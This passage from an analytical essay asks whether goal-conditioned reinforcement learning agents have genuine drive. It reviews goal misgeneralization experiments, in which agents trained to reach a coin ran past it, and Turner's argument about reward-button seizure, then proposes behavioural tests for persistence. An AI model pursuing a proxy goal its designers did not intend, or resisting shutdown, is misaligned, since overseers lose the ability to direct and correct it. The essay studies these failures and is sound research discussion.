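Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, approach drive through the *enactive* tradition, which understands perception and thought as skillful activity in the world. They distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behavior from where its standards come from. A reinforcement learner evaluates its behavior through the rewards that follow, but someone else writes the reward function. An organism gets some of its standards from the need to stay alive, and its surroundings matter to it because they can help or harm it.

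They count HER as a form of "goal discovery" because it reinterprets objectives from experience and so expands what counts as an achievement. But they conclude that no current method gives an agent norms that arise from its own organization.

"Discovery" slightly overstates what HER does. HER widens the range of achievements by counting a resting place that nobody asked for as a success, but it applies the same success test that the designer wrote for every other place.

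The requirement of self-maintenance is also open to question. People pursue many goals that have nothing to do with survival, and some that endanger it. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what a machine would have to maintain, and mention its battery, hardware and learned competence as candidates.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, goes further and argues that genuine caring requires parts that themselves care in simpler ways. In its example, a corporation still pursues profit after replacing an employee, but a volunteer club's goals change as members join or leave, because those goals come from what the members want. A goal-conditioned policy is more like the corporation, since its parts serve whatever goal it is given. The argument relies partly on the intuition that systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, don't really care about winning. But the distinction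 matters in practice, since a system that doesn't care about its goals should be easier to shut down.

### Trained for one goal, pursuing another

Training an agent on a goal also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal in new circumstances. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level and was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the right-hand end.

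They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal doesn't. Their formal definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first assumes that the agent is optimizing some reward, and is averaged over the possible rewards. The second assumes that the agent is following a policy that optimizes nothing. If the first probability is higher but the agent earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized.

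Suppose a path that skips the coin has a probability of 0.4 for an agent that seeks the right-hand end, 0.01 for one that seeks the coin, and 0.0001 for policies without a goal. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, the path's average probability for goal-seeking agents is 0.205, far above 0.0001. The probability that the agent was seeking the end is 0.4 / 0.41, or about 98%. The obstacles matter because in an empty corridor, a program that always moved right would explain the path equally well.

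The other experiments had similar results:

- Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89% of the time.
- Agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and trained where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

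None of these agents received commands, but a goal-conditioned policy could make the same kind of mistake. In the records of a pushing task, the gripper is usually beside the box when the box reaches a target. A policy could learn to bring the gripper to the target, which works as long as the box moves with it. If the box slipped away, the arm might continue to the target without it.

Relabeling should help with some of these confusions. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Hindsight goals lie wherever the agent happens to end up, so they should similarly reduce errors about location. But relabeling can't separate two things that occur together in every record, such as the box's arrival and the gripper's.

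*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) offers an explanation for such gaps. Turner argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so shapes an agent without becoming its aim. In his example, a person trains a robot to put trash in a can by pressing a button each time the robot succeeds. The presses strengthen the robot's routines for recognizing and picking up trash. If the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because its training never strengthened a tendency to seek presses. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't imply that they seek reward either, because it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. For example, if the target is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for going to red things.

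Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods such as PPO, so it doesn't automatically apply to HER. In HER's experiments with the arm, the actor learns from a critic that predicts rewards. But after training, the actor receives only the state and the goal, and it never received the relabeled rewards while it was acting. Changing a stored reward from −1 to 0 therefore affects what the agent does when it is given a goal, but doesn't give it a desire for the outcome.

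The argument is weaker for the Q-network in the bit problem because that network compares predicted rewards every time it acts. The general claim is also in dispute. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that another writer, gwern, thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

### Four tests to run on a trained agent

Anyone with a trained agent and a simulator can look for signs of drive:

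| Test | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Change the command midway | The agent turns to the new goal | The command controls its behavior |
| | It continues toward the old goal | The agent is holding on to a goal, or ignoring its goal input |
| Obstruct the path | It takes a costly detour although it could quit | The outcome is worth the cost to it |
| | It repeats the blocked movement | Habit, or ignorance of the detour |
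| Make the outcome worthless | It stops before trying the route again | Its actions depend on what the outcome is worth |
| | It carries on | A command or a habit is enough |
| Withhold the command | It brings about one outcome from many starting points | It has a lasting aim |
| | It mixes movements from different tasks | It has no aim beyond its commands |

When the goal changes during an episode, a goal-conditioned policy without memory immediately pursues the new one, because its action depends only on the current state and goal. Methods that break a distant goal into subgoals rely on this, because they change the goal repeatedly within an episode. An agent would need some form of memory to keep pursuing the old goal.

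Molinaro and Collins describe a comparable experiment with people, who chose one of two equally distant targets on a grid. Partway there, a disruption moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been faster, but they typically kept to their original choice. A goal-conditioned policy would also continue toward its original target, but only because the program didn't change the command. A fairer comparison would use an agent that chooses its own goals and let it choose again after the disruption.

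**Obstructing the path.** Schramm and colleagues' wheeled robot faced this test when an obstacle blocked its short route. The versions trained with HER and USHER reacted differently, but they also differed in how accurately they estimated their chances of success, so the result reflects a difference in competence.

A test of persistence requires an agent that knows a detour and can also give up. Suppose it can end the episode at any time by taking a single penalty of 5. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of −1 per unsuccessful step, the discounted rewards add up to −4.7 for a detour with six such steps and −5.2 for one with seven. A well-trained agent therefore takes the first detour but quits rather than take the second. With a penalty of 8, it accepts up to 15 unsuccessful steps. The agent does persist, but the designer's penalty determines for how long, whereas a hungry animal's limit would depend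 on its hunger.

This test adapts the devaluation test for rats by making the outcome worthless. Suppose glue now covers the target, so the box can't leave once it arrives, and every step there earns −3. The program places the box on the glue and lets the agent learn from that experience alone. It then returns the box to the usual starting position, gives the agent the target as its goal, and records what the agent does before it can learn anything new about the route.

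A policy that has stopped learning will push the box onto the glue, because nothing in its inputs has changed. A Q-learner might do better if it trained again on its old records. Having the box on the glue is worth −3 / (1 − 0.9) = −30. The last push onto the target is then worth 0 + 0.9 × (−30) = −27, while keeping the box away forever is worth −10. Replay can carry this change back to the start of the route, and the agent would then not carry out the command. That would be good evidence that its actions depend on the outcome's current worth, though the designer would still have set that worth.

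Two experiments with agents that receive no command come close to this test. Langosco and colleagues' agents collected more keys than they could use. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe its own negative rewards.

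Withholding the command is the most direct test of drive, but it is hard to do well because the goal input can't be left empty. A row of zeros may be the coordinates of a real place. A random command can also be misleading, since it may send the agent exploring, as it did in Bastankhah and colleagues' maze. A better method is to include a "no command" input in some training episodes, give no rewards in those episodes, and later see what the agent does with that input.

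Even then, an agent's apparent preference for an outcome may only reflect how often people commanded that outcome. In the two-action example, action b leads to outcome A 90% of the time and action a leads to A half the time. Suppose the agent always took b when commanded to reach A and a when commanded to reach B, and the program commanded A in nine episodes out of ten. A network that imitated all the agent's actions without seeing the commands would choose b 90% of the time, and so reach A in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of episodes. To check for this, one can train a second agent with the command frequencies reversed. If the second agent prefers B instead, the first agent's preference probably came only from how often each outcome was commanded.
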